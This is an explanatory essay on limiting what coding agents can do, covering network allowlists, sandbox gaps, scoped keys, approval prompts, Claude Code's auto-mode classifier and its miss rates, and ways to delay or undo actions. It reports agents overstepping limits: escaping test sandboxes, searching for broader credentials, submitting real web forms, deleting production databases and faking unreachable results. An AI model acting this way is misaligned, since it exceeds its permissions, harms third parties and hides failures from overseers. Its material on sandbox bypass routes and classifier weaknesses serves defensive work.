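OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a useful compromise in the cloud version of Codex. A setup script first runs with full internet access and installs the packages the project needs. The agent then runs without internet access unless the user has turned it on for that environment. When OpenAI introduced this option in June 2025, Willison thought it sensible to leave access off by default and offer a domain allowlist. In the local version, commands that run in the standard sandbox also have no internet access by default, according to OpenAI's documentation.

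Cursor's *Security & Network* describes the most permissive combination, in which cloud agents can reach any address and run every terminal command without approval. Cursor offers two stricter modes, but a user's choice overrides the team's default unless the company pays for the plan that can lock the setting.

According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), organisations have been able to set the agent's firewall for all their repositories since April. Previously, administrators had to configure it separately for each one. By default, repository administrators can still allow additional sites.

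In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent lists the hosts that each command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. An approved host stays open only while that command runs, which is a much narrower permission than a user's "don't ask again". But the second model could make the same mistake as the agent about what a call does.

### The invoice script under four settings

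Suppose the software company from the first section runs its invoice function in a sandbox with the live billing key. The billing service uses GET to list invoices and POST to send reminders. Unless otherwise noted, the sandbox doesn't yet contain the service's Python library.

| Setting | What happens | Emails sent | Does the company get its list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | The script stops because the library is missing | 0 | No |
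| Package sites only | The agent installs the library, but the request for invoices fails | 0 | No |
| Billing service with GET only, library already installed | The service returns 240 invoices, then the proxy refuses the first reminder and the script stops | 0 | Yes, once the agent removes the reminder line |
| Billing service in full, library already installed | Every request goes through | 240 | Yes |

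Allowing only GET requests is the one setting that prevents the emails and still lets the agent finish. It also gives the agent an error at the line that would have sent them. A method that was supposed to look up a reminder's status has tried to send a POST request, which gives the agent a good reason to read the method's documentation. The agent might instead report that it needs POST access to complete the function, and if the user grants it without asking why, the code will send the emails.

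The result depends on how the billing company built its service. If `remind` used GET, as some state-changing calls do, all 240 emails would go out. If the service used GraphQL and sent both reads and writes as POST, the rule would also block the request for the list. An operator can check this for one known service but not for every site an agent might visit.

A network rule also can't separate wanted from unwanted changes of the same kind. Let *D* be the allowed destinations and *M* the allowed methods. The proxy forwards a request with destination *d* and method *m* if

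*d* ∈ *D* and *m* ∈ *M*.

In the variation where the company wanted reminders only for the 90 customers more than 60 days late, the 90 authorised requests and the 150 unauthorised ones have the same *d* and *m*, so no choice of *D* and *M* allows the 90 without also allowing the 150. The rule helps when a task needs only part of what a service offers and the method happens to distinguish that part from the rest.

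### What an allowed site still accepts

A rule that allows access only to package registries may still let code publish packages, because registries accept uploads as well as serve downloads. `npm publish` uploads to `registry.npmjs.org`, the same host that `npm install` downloads from. PyPI receives uploads at a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`, so a list of exact hosts can leave it out. An entry for `pypi.org` that includes subdomains would allow it, and GitHub's Copilot firewall includes the subdomains of every domain an administrator adds. An agent that finds a publishing token could therefore release a package from a sandbox that its operator believed could only install them. Allowing only GET requests would block uploads to both registries.

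OpenAI's optional preset list for Codex, "Common dependencies", is broader than its name suggests. It includes `github.com`, where an agent can open issues and comment on strangers' projects, `google.com` and `azure.com`. If the Azure entry includes subdomains, it also covers `management.azure.com`, which programs use to create and delete Azure resources. In that case, an agent with an Azure credential could have set up the $375-a-month database while its operator thought it was only fetching packages. OpenAI recommends allowing only the domains and HTTP methods a task needs, and limiting the methods would also help here.

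Most domain rules also can't distinguish one customer's account from another's. Amazon's storage service is a partial exception because the name of each storage area, or bucket, can appear in the host name. Cursor tells customers who restrict their agents' network access to allow the exact host that receives the agents' screenshots and logs. A wildcard entry, `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, would let agents reach every bucket in the region, including those that belong to strangers. Railway's API uses one address for all customers' staging and production volumes. An allowlist would have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database only if it excluded that address, which would have been practical only if the staging task didn't need it.

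A proxy that can read more of the request can enforce more precise rules. GitHub lets an administrator allow one path on a site, so that an agent can fetch packages from `/project-1/` but not from `/project-2/`. Anthropic goes further in Claude Code's cloud sessions, with a separate GitHub proxy that accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session and rejects attempts to delete a branch. It also rejects every GraphQL request, so ordinary commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` don't work. An agent could presumably still create the unwanted "refund" issue in an attached repository with `gh api`, because that is an ordinary API request to an allowed repository. Somebody also has to write a proxy like this for each service, which makes sense for GitHub but hardly for a small billing company.

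Another approach is to restrict where addresses come from. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, describes a web-fetching tool that can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, not ones Claude composes itself. Anthropic designed the rule to stop an attacker from getting Claude to pack private data into an address, but it would also stop an agent from opening a guessed address such as `/invoices/1042/delete`. It would not stop the agent from opening a "delete" link that appeared in the results of an earlier fetch. The tool also supports an allowlist of domains, though Willison notes that it is tricky to choose ones through which no data can leak.

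### Traffic that never reaches the proxy

Sandbox restrictions don't cover everything an agent can do. In Claude Code, they apply to shell commands and the programs those commands start. The web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If one of those servers can send email, the agent can email customers even when its shell has no network access. GitHub's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts.

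In Claude Code's cloud sessions, storing a site's API key in an environment's "network secrets" also lets every session in that environment reach the site, usually even if the network setting would otherwise block it. An administrator who reviews only the list of allowed domains would miss this access.

Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a `curl` command is approved automatically if an existing rule allows `curl`. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry needs no approval, and code can also reach unlisted hosts unless the allowlist is locked. A developer who turns off the prompts because the sandbox seems to make them unnecessary may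 also turn off most of the network restriction.

A setting closes each of these gaps. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` prevents the retry outside the sandbox, and `strictAllowlist` blocks unlisted hosts without prompting the user. Given how often agents in Anthropic's tests tried to get past a sandbox that blocked their task, an operator who relies on the restriction should use all three.

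Network restrictions depend partly on file restrictions, because the agent must not be able to change the network settings. Claude Code normally prevents sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files. If file restrictions are off, a command can edit those files and widen its access for the next run.

### How to test a restriction from inside

The settings page shows what the operator chose, which may differ from what the sandbox enforces. A few commands reveal more:

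```bash
curl -I https://example.org                   # not listed: should fail
curl -I https://pypi.org                      # listed: should succeed
curl -I --noproxy '*' https://pypi.org        # skips the proxy: should fail
curl -d x=1 https://test.acme.example/echo    # POST under a GET-only rule: should fail
```

The first two requests show that the allowlist distinguishes between hosts. The third checks for a direct route around the proxy. The last should go to a server the company controls, so that a failed restriction does not put test data on a stranger's site. That server has to be on the allowlist, or the refusal will show only that the domain rule works. The server's logs are also better evidence than an error in the sandbox, because they show whether the request arrived.

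The agent has to run these commands, because a command that a user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. If Claude Code asks whether to allow the unlisted host, the proxy is working. The tester should decline that request and any offer to retry a command outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Codex, the test has to run after setup, since the setup script has full network access.

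A failed connection does not prove that a restriction works. In the forum thread *Codex*, a user with permissive settings found that `ping` reported an unreachable network. Another participant explained that `ping` does not use HTTP and suggested trying `curl`. In *Codex internet access not working*, a developer had allowed OpenAI's API but could not reach it from a Node.js program. The developer suspected a fault in the allowlist, but the built-in `fetch` function in that version of Node ignores proxy variables by default, which would produce the same error. An operator who tests only with that program could conclude that a host is blocked when `curl` can reach it.

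The error message helps tell these cases apart. A 403 from the proxy means the proxy refused the request, while "network is unreachable" usually means the program never used the proxy. A 401 from the service means the request reached the service without a valid credential.

Settings can also fail to take effect. In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a user who had chosen unrestricted access reported that Codex still couldn't install packages on some attempts. That failure was only inconvenient, but the opposite failure left the internet open in Anthropic's security exercises without anyone noticing. An operator should therefore test network access at the start of each unattended run, not just at installation, and test it separately for every tool that has its own route to the network.

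### What restrictions cost

None of the companies' pages on these settings gives the share of tasks that fail because of a blocked request, so it has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add packages to existing code, so once a setup script has installed a project's packages, an agent may be able to work without network access most of the time. The failure rate is much higher for an agent that writes one-off scripts, and a task such as listing invoices from a hosted service will always fail if that service is blocked.

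A GET-only rule also blocks some useful requests that only read data. For example, `git clone` over HTTPS, the usual way to copy a public repository, requests the files with POST but changes nothing on the server. An agent can often download the same files as an archive with GET, but it has to work out why `git clone` failed. The rule can also block `npm` from checking packages for known vulnerabilities, because that check uses POST.

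When an agent can't reach a site, it may hide the problem by faking what it couldn't fetch, as the agents in Matter's experiment did with missing packages. Copilot reduces this risk by adding a warning to its proposed code change that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The reviewer then knows to look for a workaround and can decide whether to allow the site.

Inconvenience can also lead users to loosen the restriction. Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, and on a Mac it can stop `gh` and `terraform` from verifying encrypted connections. Anthropic suggests excluding the affected commands from the sandbox. Excluded commands run with the user's full access, and `terraform` is the program that deleted Grigorev's course platform.

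### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

On 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing the first break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of each test environment. It had paused security tests of unreleased models while it added other layers.

The main new layer is a classifier, a program that examines the model's actions before they run. If the model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to run security exercises without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, whose key stays outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also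 have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

In their instructions, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." A configuration mistake can make the second statement false, and Anthropic thinks the false statement in its own exercises may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when the technical restriction fails.

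The August measures focused on security exercises and other high-risk environments. The browsing test behind the Philadelphia tip continued until late September. A classifier that looks for unexpected internet access is not designed to stop a test like that one, which Anthropic had given access on purpose.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) links the decision to forms that Claude submitted on real sites and restrictions it worked around. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. No developer can currently meet that condition if it is taken literally.

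One objection to restricting access is that people want agents that can use the web, and a developer can't learn how an agent behaves there from tests without it. A copied website contains only the pages and responses its builder included, so it may lack the real site's confirmation page or add one that the real site doesn't have. Anthropic's August guidance accepted that some evaluations might need access, provided the company and the tester could reliably detect and stop a run that went outside its scope.

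A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is using an offline copy of the web. If it does harm only after recognising a simulation, as Anthropic's newer models did in the reruns, an offline test might make it look more dangerous than it is on the real web. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Customers' agents keep their internet access during the suspension, so some mistakes may first be discovered on a customer's account instead of in a test.

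Still, the suspension was reasonable for the tests that caused the trouble. The Philadelphia test needed varied web pages, but it didn't need to send invented messages to the people who ran them. The police department had never agreed to take part, and a copy of its site would have recorded the same mistake without involving the department. The runs that submitted applications to the real visa site would have failed if they had been unable to reach it.

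Anthropic could restore some realism by first giving tests read-only access. A proxy that permits only GET requests would let a model see live pages and would block most form submissions, probably including the tip. It would not reliably stop the model from creating short links. Tests that need to submit something could use sites whose owners have agreed to receive it, and an allowlist could restrict the tests to those sites.

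## Limiting credentials and reviewing actions before they run

A network rule that lets a script reach the billing service allows unwanted reminders as well as wanted ones. Other defences restrict the action itself. The service can refuse an action that the credential doesn't cover, a person or a second model can review it before it runs, and the operator can tell the agent in writing what not to do.

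### Narrower keys

The service enforces a credential's scope, so the limit applies regardless of what the agent predicts its code will do. A network rule that allows only GET requests would let the reminders through if `remind` used GET, but a read-only key would still block them because the service checks permissions based on what each method does.

An operator can also issue a separate key for each task, which keeps permissions granted for one job out of the next and lets the operator cancel the key without breaking anything else. Giving keys a short lifetime limits how long a forgotten one stays dangerous, but it does little to stop a fast loop. At five requests a second, the invoice script sends its 240 reminders in 48 seconds, well within the life of a 15-minute key. The short lifetime would help the following Monday, because the key would have expired by the time the saved function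 ran.

Separate keys for staging and production let the agent write and test its function on made-up customers. But the finance team needs real invoices, so somebody eventually runs the function with a live key. If nobody has looked at the test messages in staging by then, that run sends the reminders to real customers.

Limiting a credential's permissions also protects little if the agent can find a broader credential, as it could at PocketOS. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens. Agents can also set the wrong scope when they create credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a role with full control of the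 cloud account, but an automatic reviewer stopped it.

### Keys the code never sees

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real key and attaches it to requests on their way to the service. The agent's code can use the key but can't read, save or forward it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison quotes, argues that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't be leaked from it by a user, an attacker or an inventive model.

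Leaks like this can happen even when the agent takes no forbidden step. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that loads passwords from a `.env` settings file while debugging and later includes them in an email. The user may have wanted both the debugging and the email. With a broker, the file would contain no working passwords to leak.

But a broker that attaches the key to every request only prevents theft of the key. The invoice script would still send all 240 reminders through the broker. To prevent misuse as well, the broker has to check what each request does.

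| What the script can use | Reminders from the test run | Reminders the following Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Full live key | 240 | One to each customer who still has not paid |
| Full live key, valid for 15 minutes | 240 | None, unless somebody issues a new key |
| Live key for reading only | None | None |
| Staging key | None to real customers | None, but the list contains made-up invoices |
| Broker that adds the full key to every request | 240 | One to each customer who still has not paid |
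| Broker that adds it only to requests for the list | None | None |

The last row also shows what to do when a service offers only keys with full access. The broker forwards the request that lists invoices and refuses all others. If the service uses GraphQL, the broker has to read the body of each request to decide whether to forward it.

A company that doesn't want to build a broker could have an employee export the invoices to a file every week and give the agent only the file. The agent then doesn't need the key, but the export takes some staff time and the data is slightly old. If the export is three days old, a few customers on the list will already have paid. This does no harm if a person reads the list before contacting anyone.

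### Functions supplied by the host

A stricter design gives the agent's code no general network access at all. The code can still loop, filter and calculate, but it can affect the outside world only by calling a fixed set of functions, which run on the operator's side of the sandbox. For the invoice task, one is enough:

```python
# runs outside the sandbox and holds the billing key
def list_overdue():
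    rows = billing.invoices.list(status="overdue")
    return [{"id": r.id, "customer": r.customer, "due": r.due} for r in rows]
```

If the agent's script calls `remind`, Python stops with an error because no such function exists there.

This design largely avoids the problem that no checker can predict what every program will do. Let *R* be the set of all outside changes that the supplied functions can make. Then for any program *p* that the agent writes,

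*E*(*p*, *x*, *c*) ⊆ *R*, and therefore *U* ⊆ *R* \ *A*.

The operator has to understand a handful of short functions instead of every script. Here *R* is empty, so the script can't have unintended effects however badly the agent writes it, provided that `list_overdue` only lists invoices and the script has no other way out of the sandbox.

Supplied functions can also make distinctions that a network rule can't. Suppose the company does want reminders, but only for the 90 customers more than 60 days late. A host function can look up the invoice first:

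```python
def remind_if_late(invoice_id):
    invoice = billing.invoices.get(invoice_id)
    if days_late(invoice) <= 60 or reminded_this_week(invoice):
        raise PermissionError("no reminder allowed for this invoice")
    billing.invoices.remind(invoice_id)
```

Even if the agent calls this twice for each of the 240 invoices, the company will contact at most 90 customers that week. A rule that checked only the arguments of each call, as the policies in Progent do, would have access to the invoice number but not to how late the invoice was.

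CaMeL, another system that Qu and colleagues reviewed, also fixes the sequence of tool calls, basing it on the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. It also tracks where data from each tool may go. This is meant to stop instructions planted in a web page from adding steps. It would do less to prevent the invoice accident, because the agent misunderstood the method while planning and could have included the reminder in the sequence itself.

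Neither system checks the code inside a function, so if the employee who writes `list_overdue` misreads `remind` the way the agent did, every script that calls the function sends reminders. The design also makes agents less flexible. Much of the advantage of letting agents write code came from importing existing software, and an agent confined to supplied functions has to wait for a person each time it needs a new one. Writing a function is easier to justify for a weekly invoice list than for a question somebody will ask once.

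### What a person sees before approving

Human approval needs no such preparation, which helps explain its popularity. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what the agent could access.

The person approving an action usually sees a command and has to guess its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. One of the paper's examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

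In the invoice task, most people would approve `python list_overdue.py` because it appears to do exactly what the user requested. Anyone who expected a list would refuse "send a payment reminder to customer 1042", but they can be asked about that action only if the script pauses at each call, which it can do when the host supplies the functions.

When the task does include reminders, pausing at every call gives the user 90 prompts. A single question that lists all 90 customers would be much easier to answer properly, but the software can ask it only if the script collects the reminders and submits them together.

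### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported that they approve 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet, outside APIs and connected tools (36%), which covers most external side effects, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for this, because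 a sent email or a deleted volume leaves no trace in it.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The developers were describing their own habits, and the sample was recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

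In the most direct test of whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

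The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data at risk, so some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. A developer with a live customer database would probably review actions more carefully. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer it compared with the testers.

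*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan that supports the same conclusion. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than requiring approval for each action did, so asking users to write their own policies isn't an easy solution.

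The earlier calculation of when to ask a person assumed that the person always catches the mistake. Under that assumption, a $1 question about a possible $5,000 loss is worth asking if the chance of an unwanted call is above 0.02%. With a measured catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold rises to about 0.15%, and with a catch rate of 5% it rises to 0.4%. Needless prompts seem to make people less careful with later ones, so asking about every action makes the important questions less effective.

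Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections presumably concern design, but they show that users read plans. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (displays of which lines changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. A plan or a diff gives the reader something concrete to disagree with. Neither would have exposed the invoice mistake very clearly, since the agent's plan would have been to add a column showing each reminder's status.

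A tired user's approvals can also be a poor guide to what that user wants to allow in the future. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules covered every Python or Node script. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, say tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They also found that practitioners judge a request partly by whether it fits the task, which a permanent rule can't take into account.

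### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each action may run. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026.

Anthropic's auto mode allows many actions without sending them to its classifier. These are reading or searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything the user's own rules permit, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any script. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier calls, mainly because they may contain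 an attacker's instructions.

The classifier decides in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower check in which the model reasons about the action. The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass deletion, sending data to a service the user never named, and changing shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete branches on the shared server.

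A blocked agent gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without evading it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test actions | Number | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
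| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool bearable to use, because a task with 500 calls would trigger about two false alarms instead of more than 40. It also makes the tool less safe, because the classifier lets through more than twice as many real oversteps.

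The 17% miss rate is the most important figure for accidents, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out oversteps that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

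Auto mode did much better than people on the swapped commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and actions that look like reasonable help are harder to catch. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

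The invoice script would be difficult for the classifier to assess. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the contents, so it would have both the request for a list and a call named `remind`. It might well block the script, but it wouldn't have the documentation the agent had read, and it can't check what the billing service does when it receives the call. The following Monday's run would probably be harder still, because in a new session the classifier might have only the request for a list and the command `python list_overdue.py`. The call to `remind` would be in a file saved the week before.

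When Anthropic said that its new tooling blocked all the cases in its October report, it was describing a test on known cases, which the developers could study while they built the tool. Even without that advantage, a perfect score on a small sample proves little. A tool that blocks 20 out of 20 independent cases could still have a miss rate of

1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.14,

or 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave auto mode a fairer test. It attacked the classifier, let Anthropic strengthen it, and then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, for attacks designed to fool it.

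Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger paraphrased the company as calling auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee." Monitoring also depends on people responding well to its warnings. When automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

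### What written instructions add

Instructions take little effort to write and often work, as they did in some of Anthropic's replays and in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. For the invoice task, the prompt could include "Use only the method that lists invoices. Do not contact customers. If you need anything else, stop and ask."

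The middle sentence alone might not have helped. The agent thought `remind` looked up a status, so it could have sent the 240 emails while believing it was obeying a ban on contacting customers. An instruction only prevents actions that the agent recognises as forbidden. The opening sentence is better because the agent can follow it without knowing what `remind` does. It works much like an allowlist for network addresses.

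Even a well-written instruction can drop out of a long session or have less effect on the agent over time, and the agent may work around it to finish its task. In auto mode, the instruction can also help the classifier, which reads the user's messages. "Do not contact customers" gives the classifier a clear reason to block a call that the agent has misunderstood.

### How the four compare

| Defence | What it stops | Delay | How it fails |
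|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials, brokers and host functions | Everything outside the scope, whatever the agent's reason | Almost none per call, but setup for each service | A broader key is within reach, or the task needs the risky permission |
| Human approval | Actions whose harm is visible in the prompt | From seconds to a whole night, if the user is asleep | The person stops reading, or sees only a script's name |
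| Automatic review | Most clearly dangerous commands | A short check on each reviewed action | It mistakes a vague request for consent, or can't see the effect |
| Written instructions | Actions the agent recognises as forbidden | None | The agent misreads a call, loses the rule or works around it |

Adding a second kind of review may help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

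A key's limits apply whether or not anyone notices the danger, so either reviewer is better paired with a limited key than with the other reviewer. For the weekly list, a read-only key is enough on its own, and the user doesn't have to answer any prompts about reminders. If the company wants to send reminders, a key that allows them can't prevent every mistake. A host function can refuse to send them to customers who are less than 60 days late, and a person can take a minute to check the list of 90 names before the messages go out.

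## Rehearsing, delaying and undoing actions

Limited keys and reviews don't stop every harmful action. The operator can reduce the harm by testing an action beforehand, delaying it or undoing it afterwards. The most helpful option depends on whether the action is reversible.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, for example by bringing back the old version of a file. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a second action, called a compensating action, can offset it. For example, a refund offsets a charge, although both stay on the customer's statement. An action is final if nobody can reverse or offset it. For example, no later request can make a recipient forget an email or remove a leaked customer list from a stranger's computer.

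| Class | Examples | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Overwriting a file, changing a database record | A snapshot or backup that the agent can't delete |
| Compensable | Charging a card, booking a flight | A key that prevents duplicates, and a compensating action prepared in advance |
| Final | Delivering an email, leaking data | A rehearsal, then a delay in which someone can cancel |

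Whether an action can be undone can depend on the setup and the timing. A deleted database can be restored if a backup survives, but not if the only backup was deleted with it. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday and cost the full price after that. Operators can make a dangerous action reversible by keeping a separate backup or adding a delay.

### Rehearsing

A dry run reports what code would do without doing it. In the notation of the first section, the real run causes the changes *E*(*p*, *x*, *c*). A rehearsal runs the same program with different inputs or credentials, *x*′ and *c*′, so it predicts those changes well only if *E*(*p*, *x*′, *c*′) resembles *E*(*p*, *x*, *c*).

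Many command-line tools have a dry-run option, but what it checks varies. For Amazon's virtual servers, it checks only whether the account has permission for the action, so a successful dry run of a deletion doesn't show that the deletion would be harmless. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that services instead preview the state an agent's action would produce, so that the user can approve the result.

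Terraform already works much like this. It can save a plan that lists every resource it would create, change or delete:

```bash
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.plan
terraform show cleanup.plan        # somebody reads the list here
terraform apply cleanup.plan
```

The last command carries out only the saved plan, and it won't run if the state file has changed since the plan was saved. A plan made just before Grigorev's accident would have listed his live database, but somebody other than the agent has to read the plan. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), Grigorev concluded that he had removed his last layer of safety by letting the agent plan, apply and destroy.

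When a service offers no preview, a developer can rehearse against a fake one. The invoice script needs some care here, because the billing company sends the reminders from its own servers, and a fake mail server on the laptop would catch nothing. Suppose that the staging account lets the company choose which mail server delivers its messages. The company picks a fake server that stores every message and delivers none, fills the account with 240 made-up invoices, and adds a test:

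```python
fake_mail.clear()
list_overdue_invoices()
assert fake_mail.count() == 0, f"sent {fake_mail.count()} emails"
```

The function still returns the right list, but the test fails with the message "sent 240 emails". The test catches this because someone wrote down in advance how many emails the task should send.

The rehearsal is much less useful if the agent writes the fake billing service itself:

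```python
class FakeInvoices:
    def remind(self, invoice_id):
        return "no reminder sent"      # the agent's guess at what remind does
```

This version sends no emails, so the rehearsal passes. The agent has put the same misunderstanding into the fake as into the script. A fake that records the requests the real library makes, without imitating the service, would avoid this, because its log would show 240 POST requests whatever the agent thought `remind` did.

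Even a carefully built fake can differ from the real service in ways that hide faults. A fake that always answers immediately won't show what the script does when a payment times out. If the staging account has no overdue invoices, the faulty function sends nothing during the test, and the fault goes unnoticed.

A rehearsal can also turn out to affect a live system, as in Anthropic's security exercises. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* describes a report by Bruno Lemos, a software engineer who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate data for local tests. He reported that the agent ran the tests and then a cleanup step, which emptied the users table in his production database. A rehearsal therefore needs credentials that don't work on the live system.

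### Delaying

A queue can hold outgoing messages and deletions for a set time before releasing them. If the reminders had waited for an hour, the finance team could have cancelled all 240. But someone has to notice the mistake within that hour, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the Philadelphia tip. A simple program can monitor the queue instead and, for example, freeze any task that queues more than ten messages, or even one message if the task was only to make a list.

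IT Brew (2026) describes a similar arrangement for records. An agent could have overwritten a good record with a bad one, which might have affected payouts. New records now go into a temporary buffer first. An employee receives a notice and can undo a mistake.

The delay has to apply to every way of triggering the action. According to Chandler, the PocketOS agent called an older part of Railway's API that lacked the delay used elsewhere.

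Some actions can't wait. A login code that arrives an hour late is useless, and an agent that needs a supplier's answer can't continue while its question sits in a queue. Operators can exempt such messages from the delay, preferably by listing the few kinds that must be sent immediately.

### Retrying a payment without charging twice

When the reply to a request gets lost, a script may repeat an action that has already taken effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that charges a customer for a subscription, receives only a timeout and charges them again.

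An idempotency key prevents a retried payment from going through twice, if the service supports it. The script attaches the same key to every attempt at one payment. The service stores the key with the result of the first attempt and returns that result whenever it receives the key again.

```python
key = "renewal-sub_99-2026-12"          # chosen once, before the first attempt
for attempt in range(4):                # one request and up to three retries
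    try:
        receipt = payments.charge("sub_99", 1200, idempotency_key=key)
        break
    except Timeout:
        time.sleep(2 ** attempt)        # wait longer each time
```

Suppose the renewal costs $1,200 and the first three replies get lost:

| Request | What the payment service does | What the script receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | Charges $1,200 and stores the key with the receipt | Nothing |
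| First retry | Finds the key and returns the stored receipt | Nothing |
| Second retry | The same | Nothing |
| Third retry | The same | The receipt for the first charge |

The customer pays $1,200. Without the key, the service would treat all four requests as new payments and charge $4,800. The same would happen if the agent created a new key inside the loop, which is an easy mistake. A key can also change after a crash if the software derives it from the contents of the request and the restarted agent rewords the payment note.

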